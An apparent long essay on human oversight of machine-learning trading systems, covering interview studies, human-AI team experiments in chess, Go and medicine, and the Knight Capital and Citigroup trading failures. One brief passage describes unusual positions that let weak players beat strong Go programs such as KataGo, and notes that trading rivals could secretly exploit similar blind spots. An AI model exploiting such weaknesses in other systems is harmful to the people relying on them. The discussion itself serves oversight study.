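A firm that lets someone else make decisions has to worry about whether they will serve its interests. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. ScienceNordic's *Stock markets are facing a major challenge* illustrates it with Nick Leeson, whose unauthorised trading brought down Barings Bank in 1995. Leeson stood to earn large bonuses while the bank carried the risk.

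A firm can use contracts and bonuses to try to align a human trader's interests with its own, but these don't work on a program. If a rule-based trading robot does something unwanted, the firm can at least look for the rule that caused it and the person who wrote that rule. A learning system, however, might find a profitable but illegal strategy that nobody intended.

Borch (2022), in *Machine Learning, Knowledge Risk, and Principal-agent Problems in Automated Trading*, uses 213 interviews to compare the two kinds of system. Knowledge risk is the harm that can come from using or lacking a piece of knowledge. Staff don't know how or why certain learning systems produce their trading rules, and the risk is greatest when the market changes dramatically.

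A firm can limit how much its trading system invests. Borch considers such limits important but insufficient, because it is hard to choose the right ones without understanding the system. A limit of 1,000 shares per order, for example, would prevent one enormous purchase but not a series of small orders placed and cancelled to mislead other traders.

Borch's book *Trading Beyond Understanding* calls systems that generate their own strategies "trading automatons". The term fits their daily trading better than their design, since people still choose the architecture and select and clean the data. According to the University of Copenhagen's notice of the book (2026), it draws on more than ten years of fieldwork and over 200 interviews. Hansen and Borch belonged to the same research team, so several of these publications probably draw on many of the same interviews. Their agreement is therefore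 weaker evidence than if separate teams had reached the same conclusions.

### What staff do with a puzzling trade

If a system suddenly sells all its bank shares and nobody on the desk knows why, a natural first check is whether an experienced trader might have done the same. Svetlova and Arnoldi report that financial professionals routinely override output they consider unreliable. They compare this with the plausibility checks people made on older financial models.

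Such an override is justified if the trader has information that the system lacks. Svetlova and Arnoldi's interviewees gave the example of a key executive who is about to leave a company, which a system trained on past data cannot anticipate. But if the trader overrides the sale merely because she finds it odd, she may be blocking a trade based on something the system detected and she missed. If a desk accepted only the trades it would have made anyway, the system would speed up its trading without giving it new ideas.

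Staff can also use software that highlights which inputs mattered most to a decision. Several interviewees thought these tools had largely solved the problem of explaining their systems. Svetlova and Arnoldi disagree, because the tools report correlations, not causes. An interviewee described a system for judging loans that listed "length of employment" as a factor without making clear whether the applicant had been in the job too long or not long enough. Similarly, a trader who learns that "trading volume" led to the sale of the bank shares doesn't know whether the volume was too high or too low.

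When people can't tell why a model traded as it did, they often explain it with a story about the market, such as that the system "expected" interest rates to rise or noticed that other funds were selling. One interviewee said that people can take whatever "economic intuition story" they want from the results, which, if true, makes asking for a story a poor test of a strategy.

Requiring a convincing explanation for each strategy helps a firm select real ones only if staff can reject bad explanations. In a made-up example, 100 strategies pass their backtests, 25 because they found a real pattern and 75 by luck. Staff approve the strategies they can explain, including 20 of the real ones. If they explain the lucky ones at the same rate, they also approve 60 of those, and 25% of the approved strategies are real, the same share as before. If they explain only 20 of the lucky ones, half of the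 approved strategies are real.

A firm can also reduce the amount at stake without deciding whether the system is right. *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) reports that firms tend to scale up new strategies gradually. Cutting the size of a puzzling strategy follows the same logic in reverse. Halving every order roughly halves both the potential loss and the potential gain.

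The last resort is the kill switch, which cancels all of a firm's waiting orders. Firms routinely use it after heavy losses, but they can also use it when they can't monitor a system properly. Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people, has traded only by machine learning since 2014. In February 2017, a ship's anchor cut the two undersea cables through which it monitored its system. The system could still trade because it ran on a computer next to the exchange's own near Chicago. Staff had a slower way to monitor it but decided this wasn't good enough, and they used the kill switch almost 30 minutes after learning of the fault.

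A kill switch works even if nobody understands the system, so it is useful to a firm that can't explain its trades. But cancelling orders does not undo trades already made. If the system had bought 5,000 shares and was about to sell them, the firm still owns them, and someone has to decide what to do with them.

In 2018 Tyler Capital also hired an American law firm to simulate a market disaster and then question staff as a regulator might. The engineers had to loosen some of the usual controls to make the system go wrong badly enough for the simulation. The law firm judged the protections extremely strong, but Tyler Capital still tightened some of its monitoring afterwards. An exercise like this can show whether staff know their procedures and can defend them, but they could do both without knowing why the network makes a particular trade.

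### Do reasons matter if the results are good?

Not everyone thinks a firm needs to know why its model works. At a 2018 conference that Hansen attended, someone asked a data scientist from a Dutch clearing bank why the team had run so few tests on its model for detecting unusual data. The data scientist replied, "Because it works. And I have deadlines too!"

A more careful argument for the same attitude compares networks to people. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a Bank of England speech, Hall points out that people are predictable when others understand how they react, even though nobody can interpret the firing of their brain cells. A firm could similarly test how its network reacts to different markets, set limits on its losses and stop asking why the network reacts that way. This seems sensible as long as the tests cover the conditions it will meet.

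A strategy whose profits fade is a harder case. If a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of S suddenly stops working, the shortfall in profit will on average reach two standard deviations after 4/S² years. The time needed varies enormously:

| Annual Sharpe ratio before the strategy stopped working | Time until the shortfall averages two standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 10 | About 10 trading days |
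| 2 | 1 year |
| 1 | 4 years |

A high-frequency firm that makes small, steady profits can therefore rely on its results to show whether a strategy still works. A fund that holds shares for months might trade a strategy that has stopped working for years before the results made the failure clear. A loss limit may not help, because the strategy may earn about nothing.

A firm that knows why a strategy makes money could find out sooner why its profits have fallen. Lange (2016), in *Organizational Ignorance*, describes a strategy that uses price changes in US Treasury bonds in New York to trade the related futures in Chicago. The ordinary connection took 13 milliseconds, while a microwave link took about 8. A firm with the microwave link makes money by trading about five milliseconds before firms without it. If its profits fall, it can find out straight away whether its rivals have bought the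 same link.

When a strategy based on a pattern nobody understands starts losing money, the firm's profit record looks much the same whichever of four causes is responsible. Rivals may have found the same pattern, in which case the firm might have to trade faster or give up. If the market has changed, retraining might help. If the pattern was only ever noise, the firm should scrap the strategy, and if the system has merely been unlucky, the firm should do nothing.

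Statistical monitoring can narrow this down. Some of Svetlova and Arnoldi's interviewees watch for model drift, in which a system gradually becomes less reliable as conditions change. One measure they use is the population stability index, which compares recent data with the training data. It sorts the data into groups and adds up

(recent share − training share) × ln(recent share / training share)

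If 20% of days were volatile during training and 40% are volatile now, the index is about 0.20, which many analysts would treat as a moderate warning. The index is zero if the proportion has not changed. It could also be zero after rivals had discovered the pattern, because the inputs might look the same as before while the profits disappeared. One interviewee said it is often difficult to step in early enough to stop a model from drifting. Staff therefore also rely on experience.

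The case for ignoring why a strategy works is strongest for fast strategies with frequent results and weakest for slow ones. But a wrong explanation can be worse than none. If a manager believes a strategy profits from other investors' panic, she may blame a bad year on a calm market and keep the strategy running, even though the pattern it relied on has disappeared.

### Secrecy between desks

Sometimes staff can't explain a program because their employer keeps its workings secret from them. Lange visited five high-frequency trading firms, spending from a few hours to six weeks at each, and interviewed 82 people in the industry. In some firms, walls separated the desks. Most traders had filters on their screens so that only someone directly in front could read the code.

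The fastest firms usually divided the work too. A trader turned an idea into formulas and split it among developers, who might work for several traders and each saw only fragments of the strategy. A separate team set limits on prices and losses. One trader compared the work to doing a jigsaw without the picture. A partner at a firm that supplies technology to such traders said that even the head of trading sometimes doesn't know what an algorithm is doing.

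This kind of opacity has a different remedy from a neural network's. People wrote these programs piece by piece, so a manager could probably get an explanation by giving one capable person access to all the code. The same person might learn very little from seeing every number in a large network.

The secrecy is meant to prevent copying. A lawyer who used to run such a firm told Lange that theft is hard to prove and that a competitor is already using the strategy by the time anyone does. One chief executive wanted secrecy to keep the firm's strategies different, because traders can't imitate colleagues' strategies they can't see. The arrangement also makes it easier to comply with regulations, since managers know who worked on which part of the code. But traders and developers learn less from each other, and some firms gave people access to more of the code the longer they stayed.

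Blocking imitation inside the firm made people look for information elsewhere. Lange watched traders interview a programmer for a job. They asked which firm he worked for, what types of order it used and how long it held its positions. He answered some questions but admitted he couldn't read all the code of the system he had put together. When he mentioned an old non-disclosure agreement, the head of algorithmic trading dismissed it as unenforceable.

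A trader explained that such conversations matter because the order book shows trades but not the intention behind them. Formal inference from trades has the same difficulty. The traders mainly wanted to hear about faster technology, unfamiliar order types and cheaper deals with exchanges, which are easier to pass on in an interview than a whole strategy. A Chicago software developer told Hansen and Borch that his old firm had hired people to recreate machine-learning strategies that had made money elsewhere, but that they seldom succeeded.

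The traders also imitated each other's secrecy. One knew that Lange couldn't read his code but refused to show it to her during the day, because he didn't want colleagues to see him doing so. When everyone had left, he explained the system in detail. A researcher who had visited only once might have thought that he didn't understand it. Managers can also have trouble getting information from traders. One chief executive asked Lange to turn off her recorder and tell him what she had learned, since the traders would never reveal their intentions to him.

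Lange combined material from several firms into one account to protect people's identities. The account shows how secrecy can work, but not how common each practice is.

### What firms said in 2026

Trading firms stress human judgement in their public statements. Citadel's policy, for example, is to leave investment theses to people. Hedgeweek reported in October, relying on Business Insider's coverage of a conference, that some Citadel teams have built AI versions of themselves that can do research independently. Citadel's interim chief technology officer said that strict controls keep AI agents inside designated environments. A partner at Bridgewater was less confident, and said that the problem of preventing such agents from exposing a firm to security or operational risks was still unsolved.

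Man Group's warning against "cognitive surrender" is consistent with older press reports, cited by Hansen and Borch, that the firm and the asset manager BlackRock both shelved machine-learning models they could not explain. Acadian's description of human oversight, reported by Lyudvig, concerns a later step, the execution of trades. The two kinds of oversight are hard to compare, because someone checking an investment idea has time to ask for evidence, while someone watching orders go out may have only a few seconds.

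Two Sigma, another investment firm, automatically tracks who owns each AI agent and which tools the agent can use, according to *Citadel Securities, Two Sigma and Bridgewater Detail AI Use Cases* (Robinson, 2026). Managers can use this record to see whom to ask about a puzzling result, much as they could use the division into teams at Lange's firms, though the owner may not be able to explain the result.

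In all these statements, firms are describing themselves, and they have good reason to reassure clients and regulators. Hedgeweek describes no formal procedure for human sign-off. To judge whether sign-off has any effect, an outsider would need to know how many proposals people reviewed, how long they spent on each, how many they rejected and how the rejected ones would have performed. A person who approves 500 proposals a day and rejects none has a formal role but exercises no real oversight. *AI assistants for human overseers?* (Bowie, 2026) reports that speakers at a Bloomberg event stressed the importance of human involvement, and asks how long it will last.

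One of Svetlova and Arnoldi's interviewees, who develops AI trading software, said with some sarcasm that many traders would take a product's compliance with regulations as an excuse to rely on it heavily. Formal approval could therefore make people less careful.

### Whether the explanations are true

Interviews are good evidence of what people say about their models, and fieldwork can also show what they do. Min and Borch compared statements from staff at different levels of Tyler Capital with internal documents and their own observations, and concluded that the firm was genuinely committed to reliability. However, staff can be sincere and still give a false explanation of their model, even if everyone at the firm believes it.

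Staff can be wrong about why a system made a trade, or right about that but wrong about why the trade made money. Suppose they decide that the system sold its bank shares because interest rates were rising, and that the sale made money because higher rates hurt banks. The profit isn't proof of either explanation, since a system can make money on a trade for a reason that nobody has thought of.

The firm can partly test the claim about the system by giving a copy the same data with interest rates held steady. If the copy still sells, rising rates were not necessary for the sale. But interest rates, bond prices and exchange rates tend to move together, so changing only one may create market conditions that were absent from the system's training data. The firm may then learn little from the test about how the system normally behaves.

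Researchers can test explanation tools more cleanly when they already know the answer. KeAi's *Interpretability in deep learning for finance* (2026) describes a study of neural networks fitted to the Heston model, a well-known formula for pricing options, to find out whether the tools show what a network has learned or only produce attractive pictures. Researchers can compare each explanation with the model's mathematics. A trading desk can't check its explanation of a real share price this way, because nobody has a formula for that price.

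Most of the interviews with machine-learning users took place between 2017 and 2020, before firms could ask a language model to explain a trade, and they included only people willing to talk. A firm that wanted better evidence about its own overrides could record the reason for each one when it happens and let a copy of the system keep trading in simulation as if nobody had intervened. After a few hundred overrides, it could see which reasons had gone with better results.

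## Experiments in chess, Go, medicine and other expert work

A trading firm would need records of a few hundred overrides to learn whether its staff improve on their system. Researchers in other fields already have such evidence, because they can give people and AI systems the same test and mark the answers.

### The 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The participants included doctors, students and online workers.

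To compare different tests, the researchers divided each difference in performance by the standard deviation of the scores. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a result of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points. On average, teams scored 0.64 higher on this scale than people working alone but 0.23 lower than the better of the person and the AI, so they did not achieve complementarity.

A small part of the shortfall could be a statistical effect. Researchers use the test results to decide which side was better, and the side that scored higher probably had some luck. If the person and the AI were equally good and each average came from 50 independent measurements, this luck alone would create an apparent loss of about 0.08. The effect is much smaller when one side is far better than the other.

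Teams lost 0.27 on average when choosing from a fixed set of options and gained 0.19 when creating something, such as a text or an image. The gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes routine parts that an AI can fill in after a person has supplied the idea. In most of the choosing tasks, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their teams gained 0.22 on average, but with so few results this could also be due to chance.

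It mattered even more who was better alone. Teams gained 0.46 when the person was the stronger partner and lost 0.54 when the AI was. One of the pooled studies shows the contrast well, because the AI was equally accurate in both of these tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

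Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The participants who read hotel reviews did only slightly better than guessing, so they had little basis for overriding the AI. They would have scored four points higher if they had always accepted its answer.

### Newer experiments with generative AI

The same researchers have since built a review that updates itself. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents search for experiments on generative AI, read the papers and extract the results. By late October 2026, the review covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better partner alone by 0.35.

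The second figure looks worse than the earlier 0.23, but it falls to 0.20 when the most unusual experiments are excluded. It also comes from only 54 experiments, compared with 451 for the first figure, because most researchers still do not test the AI alone. There is no clear sign that teams have become better or worse at combining their strengths.

Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This supports dividing the work, although researchers may have divided it mainly in tasks where this was easy. Teams also improved more on the results of people working alone when the AI gave explanations, whereas the 2024 review had found no significant effect of explanations. This doesn't prove that people understood the explanations, because if the AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise their scores.

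The review accepts only peer-reviewed papers, so many of its experiments used models that are now old. Newer models outperform people on more tasks. If the pattern from 2024 still holds, teams in which a person makes the final decision will fall further behind the AI alone. The automated method could also introduce mistakes. The researchers and a separate AI agent each checked samples of 30 papers at every stage, which would reveal frequent errors but could miss rarer ones.

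### Doctors with good advice

Medical experiments help explain how experts can lose the benefit of good advice. In a randomised trial that Goh and colleagues published in 2024, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases, some with GPT-4 and some with only their usual reference materials. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

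The doctors who used GPT-4 may have rejected correct diagnoses, but some may never have received them. The researchers wrote the prompt for GPT-4's solo attempts, while each doctor decided what to ask. A doctor who asked about one symptom might have received a worse answer than the researchers got by entering the whole case.

Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023) by showing radiologists the AI's predictions for chest X-rays directly. The predictions did not always improve the diagnoses. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also showed correlation neglect, treating the two opinions as independent even though both came from the same image.

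These mistakes can partly cancel out. A radiologist who counts the same evidence twice becomes too confident, but if she also gives the AI too little weight, she changes her mind less. Training that only persuaded her to trust the AI more could therefore make her overconfident. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to avoid both mistakes, it is usually better to have either the AI or a radiologist handle a case alone.

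The radiologists did benefit from information about the patient's history. Hemmer and colleagues similarly note that a radiologist can talk to the patient and read the medical record, while an AI model may have only the scan. A stock analyst who talks to a company's suppliers has the same kind of advantage.

### Human-plus-computer chess

A person's contribution can also disappear because the machine improves. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. By the early 2000s, top players said they could no longer beat the best programs running on ordinary computers, according to *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024).

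For some years, however, a person with a program could still beat the program alone. In 1998 Kasparov drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. A month earlier, he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. In 2005 two amateurs with three computers won an online tournament against opponents who included grandmasters with their own computers. The amateurs were much weaker at chess than the grandmasters but very good at deciding which positions to examine and which program's analysis to trust.

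Programs have since become so strong that people can rarely improve on their moves, which can turn a useful human partner into a harmful one. Suppose a program makes 10 bad moves in 100 difficult positions. Its human partner corrects half of them but also replaces three good moves with bad ones, so the team makes eight bad moves. A later program makes only one bad move in 100. If she still corrects half of the errors and spoils three good moves, the team averages 3.5 bad moves, compared with one for the program alone. Her judgement is as good as before, but she has far fewer errors to correct.

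She could override the program less often, but she would have to be very selective, because with the later program even one mistaken override in 100 positions would do more harm than her corrections did good. She might still reasonably choose which opening to play against a particular opponent.

### Finding new ideas inside AlphaZero

People can also learn from a stronger machine and then apply those lessons without its help. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find chess ideas that AlphaZero uses but people do not, and to teach them to grandmasters. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

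AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into thousands of numbers. The program also searches through possible continuations and prefers some to others. The researchers looked for a pattern in the numbers that was stronger in the continuation AlphaZero preferred than in those it rejected. They represented the pattern as a list of weights, v. If z⁺ stands for the numbers at one step of the preferred line and z⁻ for those at the same step of a rejected line, the weights have to satisfy

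v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. For plans that prevent something, the inequality is reversed. Among the lists that satisfy it, the researchers chose the one whose weights had the smallest total size, ignoring plus and minus signs. This leaves most weights at zero and so keeps the pattern simple.

In a made-up example, the preferred line gives the numbers 2, 5 and 1, and the rejected line gives 2, 1 and 4. Weights of 0, 1 and 0 produce totals of 5 and 1, so the second number is enough to tell the two lines apart. The researchers call such a list of weights a concept, though at this stage it has no name and nobody knows what it means in chess.

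The researchers looked for advanced ideas in positions on which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength, so the stronger one would score about 61% against the other. Ideas that only the stronger version used had probably appeared late in training.

The researchers next tested whether each concept could be taught. The "student" was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. The students improved more with these examples than with random positions from AlphaZero's games, so they had learned something more specific than general chess skill. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

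The last filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and then from patterns in games between human grandmasters. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. This removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would have survived both filters. A concept that passes is less typical of the human games in the sample, but some players might still understand it.

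### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They attempted the puzzles unaided, studied the same positions with AlphaZero's continuations, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

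| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which prompted Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance left Black's king more exposed, so AlphaZero could then give up its queen for a bishop and a knight, a trade most players would reject because a queen is normally worth much more. The same sacrifice would have lost the game if the pawn had stayed on its original square.

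The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the next four. He called one of the ideas useful but "not natural". The researchers had trouble describing the concept and say it is not clear exactly what its positions have in common. People can therefore learn from a machine's examples even when nobody can put the lesson into words.

The evidence is still limited. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and the paper gives a standard error of 0.12. But if the concepts are independent, eight gains, three ties and two losses with this average imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is then at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, which would still be unusual by chance but is much weaker evidence than the published standard error implies.

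There was also no comparison group. After seeing a dozen strange solutions, a grandmaster might simply start looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues doubt this explains much, because players at this level always look for surprising ideas. They could test it by teaching other grandmasters with random positions from AlphaZero's games, as they did with the AI students.

### Go after AlphaGo

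Go provides much more data, though without a controlled experiment. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and programs of similar strength soon became available to everyone. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a later program, KataGo, to judge 5.8 million moves made by professionals since 1950. If KataGo's best move gave a 54% chance of winning and the player's move gave 51%, the player scored 97 out of 100.

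The quality of moves changed little between 1950 and 2016 and then rose sharply. Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier. Before the strong programs arrived, the first new move in a game was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards it was 0.09 points worse, so new moves had improved more than familiar ones.

The researchers tested whether players had simply memorised the program's moves. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's first choice, but the other 60% improved as well. Moves made immediately after an opponent left the program's preferred line also improved, as did the 21st to 50th moves. Memorised sequences are of little use at that stage, because by the 21st move 99% of games have reached a sequence that nobody has played before.

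These tests rule out memorised first choices as the whole explanation, but not every form of copying. A player who memorised another program's first choice would count as disagreeing with KataGo. Players could also copy a shape that works in many positions without knowing why.

### What the players needed to see

*Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) used the timing of two events to find out what helped Go players learn from AI. The published games of AlphaGo showed only its moves. From October 2017, the free program Leela Zero also showed the other moves it had evaluated, its estimated chance of winning after each one and its predicted continuation of the game.

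Across 1.3 million moves by Korean Go professionals, the average gap between the players' choices and an AI program's hardly narrowed after AlphaGo's victory. It narrowed clearly after Leela Zero's release, mostly in each player's first 50 moves of a game. Players who lacked access to the programs during compulsory military service did not improve in the same way. Service may also have left them less time to practise, so access to the programs was probably not the only difference.

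The researchers conclude that people learned by seeing the AI's reasoning. The essayist Karlsson doubts this, because users of a popular program for viewing Leela Zero's analysis seem mainly to look for moves after which their chance of winning suddenly drops. Karlsson suggests instead that players improved by seeing huge numbers of AI moves, without studying the reasoning. Leela Zero gave players more examples, immediate feedback and a view of its calculations together, so researchers cannot tell from its release date which of these mattered. An experiment could give one group only the program's moves, a second the moves with winning chances, and a third the expected continuations as well.

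### Copying and understanding

Opening moves provide the strongest evidence of copying. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) counted the eight-move patterns that Go professionals play in the corners of the board. The four most common patterns made up between 8% and 13% of the total before the AI programs, and as much as 37% afterwards. By a standard measure of concentration, variety fell from the equivalent of 200 equally common patterns to 20.

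The strongest players converged most. In 2021, ten patterns made up 67% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 53% for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that the best players are most able to understand moves that come without explanations. But players who were only good at memorising would converge in the same way. Players may rely on both understanding and memory, at different stages of the game. They now spend less time on the standard patterns and more on later positions, which they cannot prepare with a program.

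AI's apparent effect on Go depends on which part of the game researchers study. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied the first two moves of more than 118,000 games since 1600 and found that AI had disrupted them only modestly and briefly. Players may begin the game much as before but then use patterns learned from the programs.

Chess players seem to have gained less than Go players from the latest programs. Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite chess players and found fairly steady improvement over four decades, with no clear jump when programs based on neural networks appeared. Chess players had already trained with very strong programs for about 20 years, whereas Go players gained access to such programs very suddenly. The data end in 2021, so a slower effect may have appeared since.

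*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that separates learning a rule from repeating moves. Players make ten moves through a network in which each link adds or subtracts points. A player who always avoids losses can earn up to 200 points per move, or 2,000 in total, but accepting three losses of 50 points at the start gives access to links worth 400 and a total of up to 2,650.

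The researchers formed 30 groups, each with five generations of players. Half of the groups began with five people and three programs trained by Q-learning, and the other half had only people. Players in later generations could choose someone from the previous generation to learn from. Only one of the 600 people in the human-only groups discovered the better strategy independently. In nine of the 15 mixed groups, people were still using it in the last generation, long after the programs had gone.

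Each player met new networks every time, so memorising a route would not have worked. In each later generation of the mixed groups, about 30% to 50% of the people also wrote that they accepted losses on purpose. Many had therefore understood the rule well enough to state it, even though the programs had not explained it. The rule was short, however, and in pilot tests people could not learn or pass on strategies that required long, precise sequences of moves.

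### Blind spots in strong Go programs

A student can also learn a teacher's mistakes. Researchers later discovered that some of the strongest Go programs, including KataGo, badly misjudged certain unusual positions, which their users had not suspected. An opponent who knew how to create these positions could win despite being much weaker in ordinary play.

Such positions rarely occur in normal professional games, so the blind spots probably have little effect on KataGo's ratings of human moves. They matter more to people who rely on a program because of its record, since KataGo's millions of good moves in ordinary positions did not show how it would handle a position designed to defeat it. A trading system's rivals have a financial reason to look for similar weaknesses, and a rival who finds one will make more money by keeping it secret.

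### From games and proofs to trades

The most useful lesson for trading firms is to divide work between people and AI according to what each does well. A trader deciding whether to accept a system's order is making the kind of choice on which human-AI teams have usually done worse than the better partner alone. Writing an investment report is closer to the creative tasks, on which teams have done better. This is only a rough guide, since the two reviews cover many fields and the results vary widely.

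A firm could also use the method that Schut and colleagues used with the grandmasters. It could collect situations in which its trading system and a weaker version disagree, show some to its traders and test the traders on others. But marking the answers would be harder than in chess, because the trading system's choice may be wrong, whereas AlphaZero's move is almost certainly better than a grandmaster's. Traders who learned to agree with the system might only be learning its errors.

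Go players can use a program to evaluate every move within seconds. Traders have no comparable tool, and the profit on a trade is a poor substitute. In Brinkmann and colleagues' experiment, 87% of participants chose to learn from the player with the highest score, which worked because scores reflected skill. When the researchers simulated very noisy rewards, good strategies that were hard to pass on did not spread or survive.

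Trading results over a few weeks are too noisy to identify the most skilled trader reliably. Suppose five traders take equal risks for six weeks. One has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1, and the other four have no skill and make nothing on average. If their results are independent and follow a bell curve, the skilled trader will come first only about 29% of the time, so someone who copied the leader would usually be copying a trader with no skill.

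Chess and Go also differ from trading because their rules do not change when people learn to play better, so a sound opening stays sound after every professional has learned it. But if 20 firms learn to buy the same shares just before a regular price rise, their orders will push the price up earlier and may remove the profit. If traders converged as Choi and colleagues found Go players did, a strategy that was excellent when the first firm discovered it could become worthless.

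The contrast is even sharper in mathematics, where some of the proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 are written in a formal language, so a computer can check every step. Mathematicians can therefore know that a result is true before anyone understands the whole argument. They still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but that statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

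A computer could also prove some facts about a trading program, such as that it never sends an order for more than 1,000 shares, but not that its next trade will make money, because that depends on future news and on what other traders do.

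## What human supervision of trading systems has and has not caught

A rule that no order may exceed 1,000 shares is easy for a computer to enforce and for a supervisor to understand. Official records of trading failures show how much protection such rules give, and what people did when the rules were missing. These records are more detailed than most firms' own accounts because regulators can demand internal emails and logs. But they cover only failures serious enough to investigate, so they can't show how often supervision works.

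### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. Its order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case brought by the US securities regulator, the SEC, the router still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares traded for each customer order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer have stopped by itself.

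In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched the old function on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, so the setting still started Power Peg on the eighth.

| Time (New York) | What staff could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| From 27 July | One server still has the old code | Nobody checks the technician's work |
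| 1 August, 8:01 to 9:30 | 97 automatic emails report the error "Power Peg disabled" | Nobody acts on them, because Knight did not design these emails as alerts and staff seldom read them |
| 9:30, market opens | Senior staff see large positions building up in an account for unmatched trades | Technicians look for the cause while the router keeps trading |
| During the next 45 minutes | The orders continue | Technicians remove the new code from the seven good servers, which starts Power Peg there too |

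Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million and paid another $12 million in the first case under the US market access rule (SEC, 2013).

Knight's staff noticed the problem almost immediately, but they tried to find the cause before stopping the orders. They undid the latest change, which is a sensible first step after most software failures, but this made matters worse because the fault was on the one server that the change had missed. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders whatever the cause, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do that.

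The account where the positions built up had a $2 million limit. If the positions grew at an even pace, they passed it in about a second. No software enforced the limit, and the monitoring tool did not display it, so whoever was watching had to remember it. The tool's figures also became inaccurate when trading was heavy.

Knight had already been warned in October 2011, when one of its desks kept using data from a weekend test after trading resumed on Monday and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected the system involved without asking whether its other systems might also send erroneous orders.

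### Citigroup, 2022

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, investigated what happened. The times below come from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

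| Time (London) | What people saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 08:48 | The team that monitors the firm's own orders has staff on leave | It hands over to a team that normally watches clients' orders |
| 08:54 | The trader enters 58 million as the number of index units instead of the dollar amount, which creates a basket worth $444 billion | The trader checks one field, sees −58,000,000 and continues |
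| 08:56 | A window lists 711 warnings, with 18 visible at a time | The trader overrides every warning that allows it, without scrolling down |
| 08:56 | A second window gives the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion | The trader clicks "OK" |
| Next few minutes | The covering team receives 284 alerts about large orders, and European shares fall | The team phones other desks and reads the news to find out why the market is falling |
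| 09:07 | The trader expects to see a long position of $1.075 billion and finds a short position of $800 million, growing rapidly | The trader finds the error and, after several attempts, cancels the orders at 09:10:30 |
| 09:31 | Another monitoring team notices the alerts | It emails the covering team, gets no reply and tries again four hours later |

The trader checked a field that should have shown the basket's value. A price feed was down, so the software multiplied the 58 million units by −1 instead of by the index price of $7,684.40. By coincidence, the result was almost exactly the number the trader expected.

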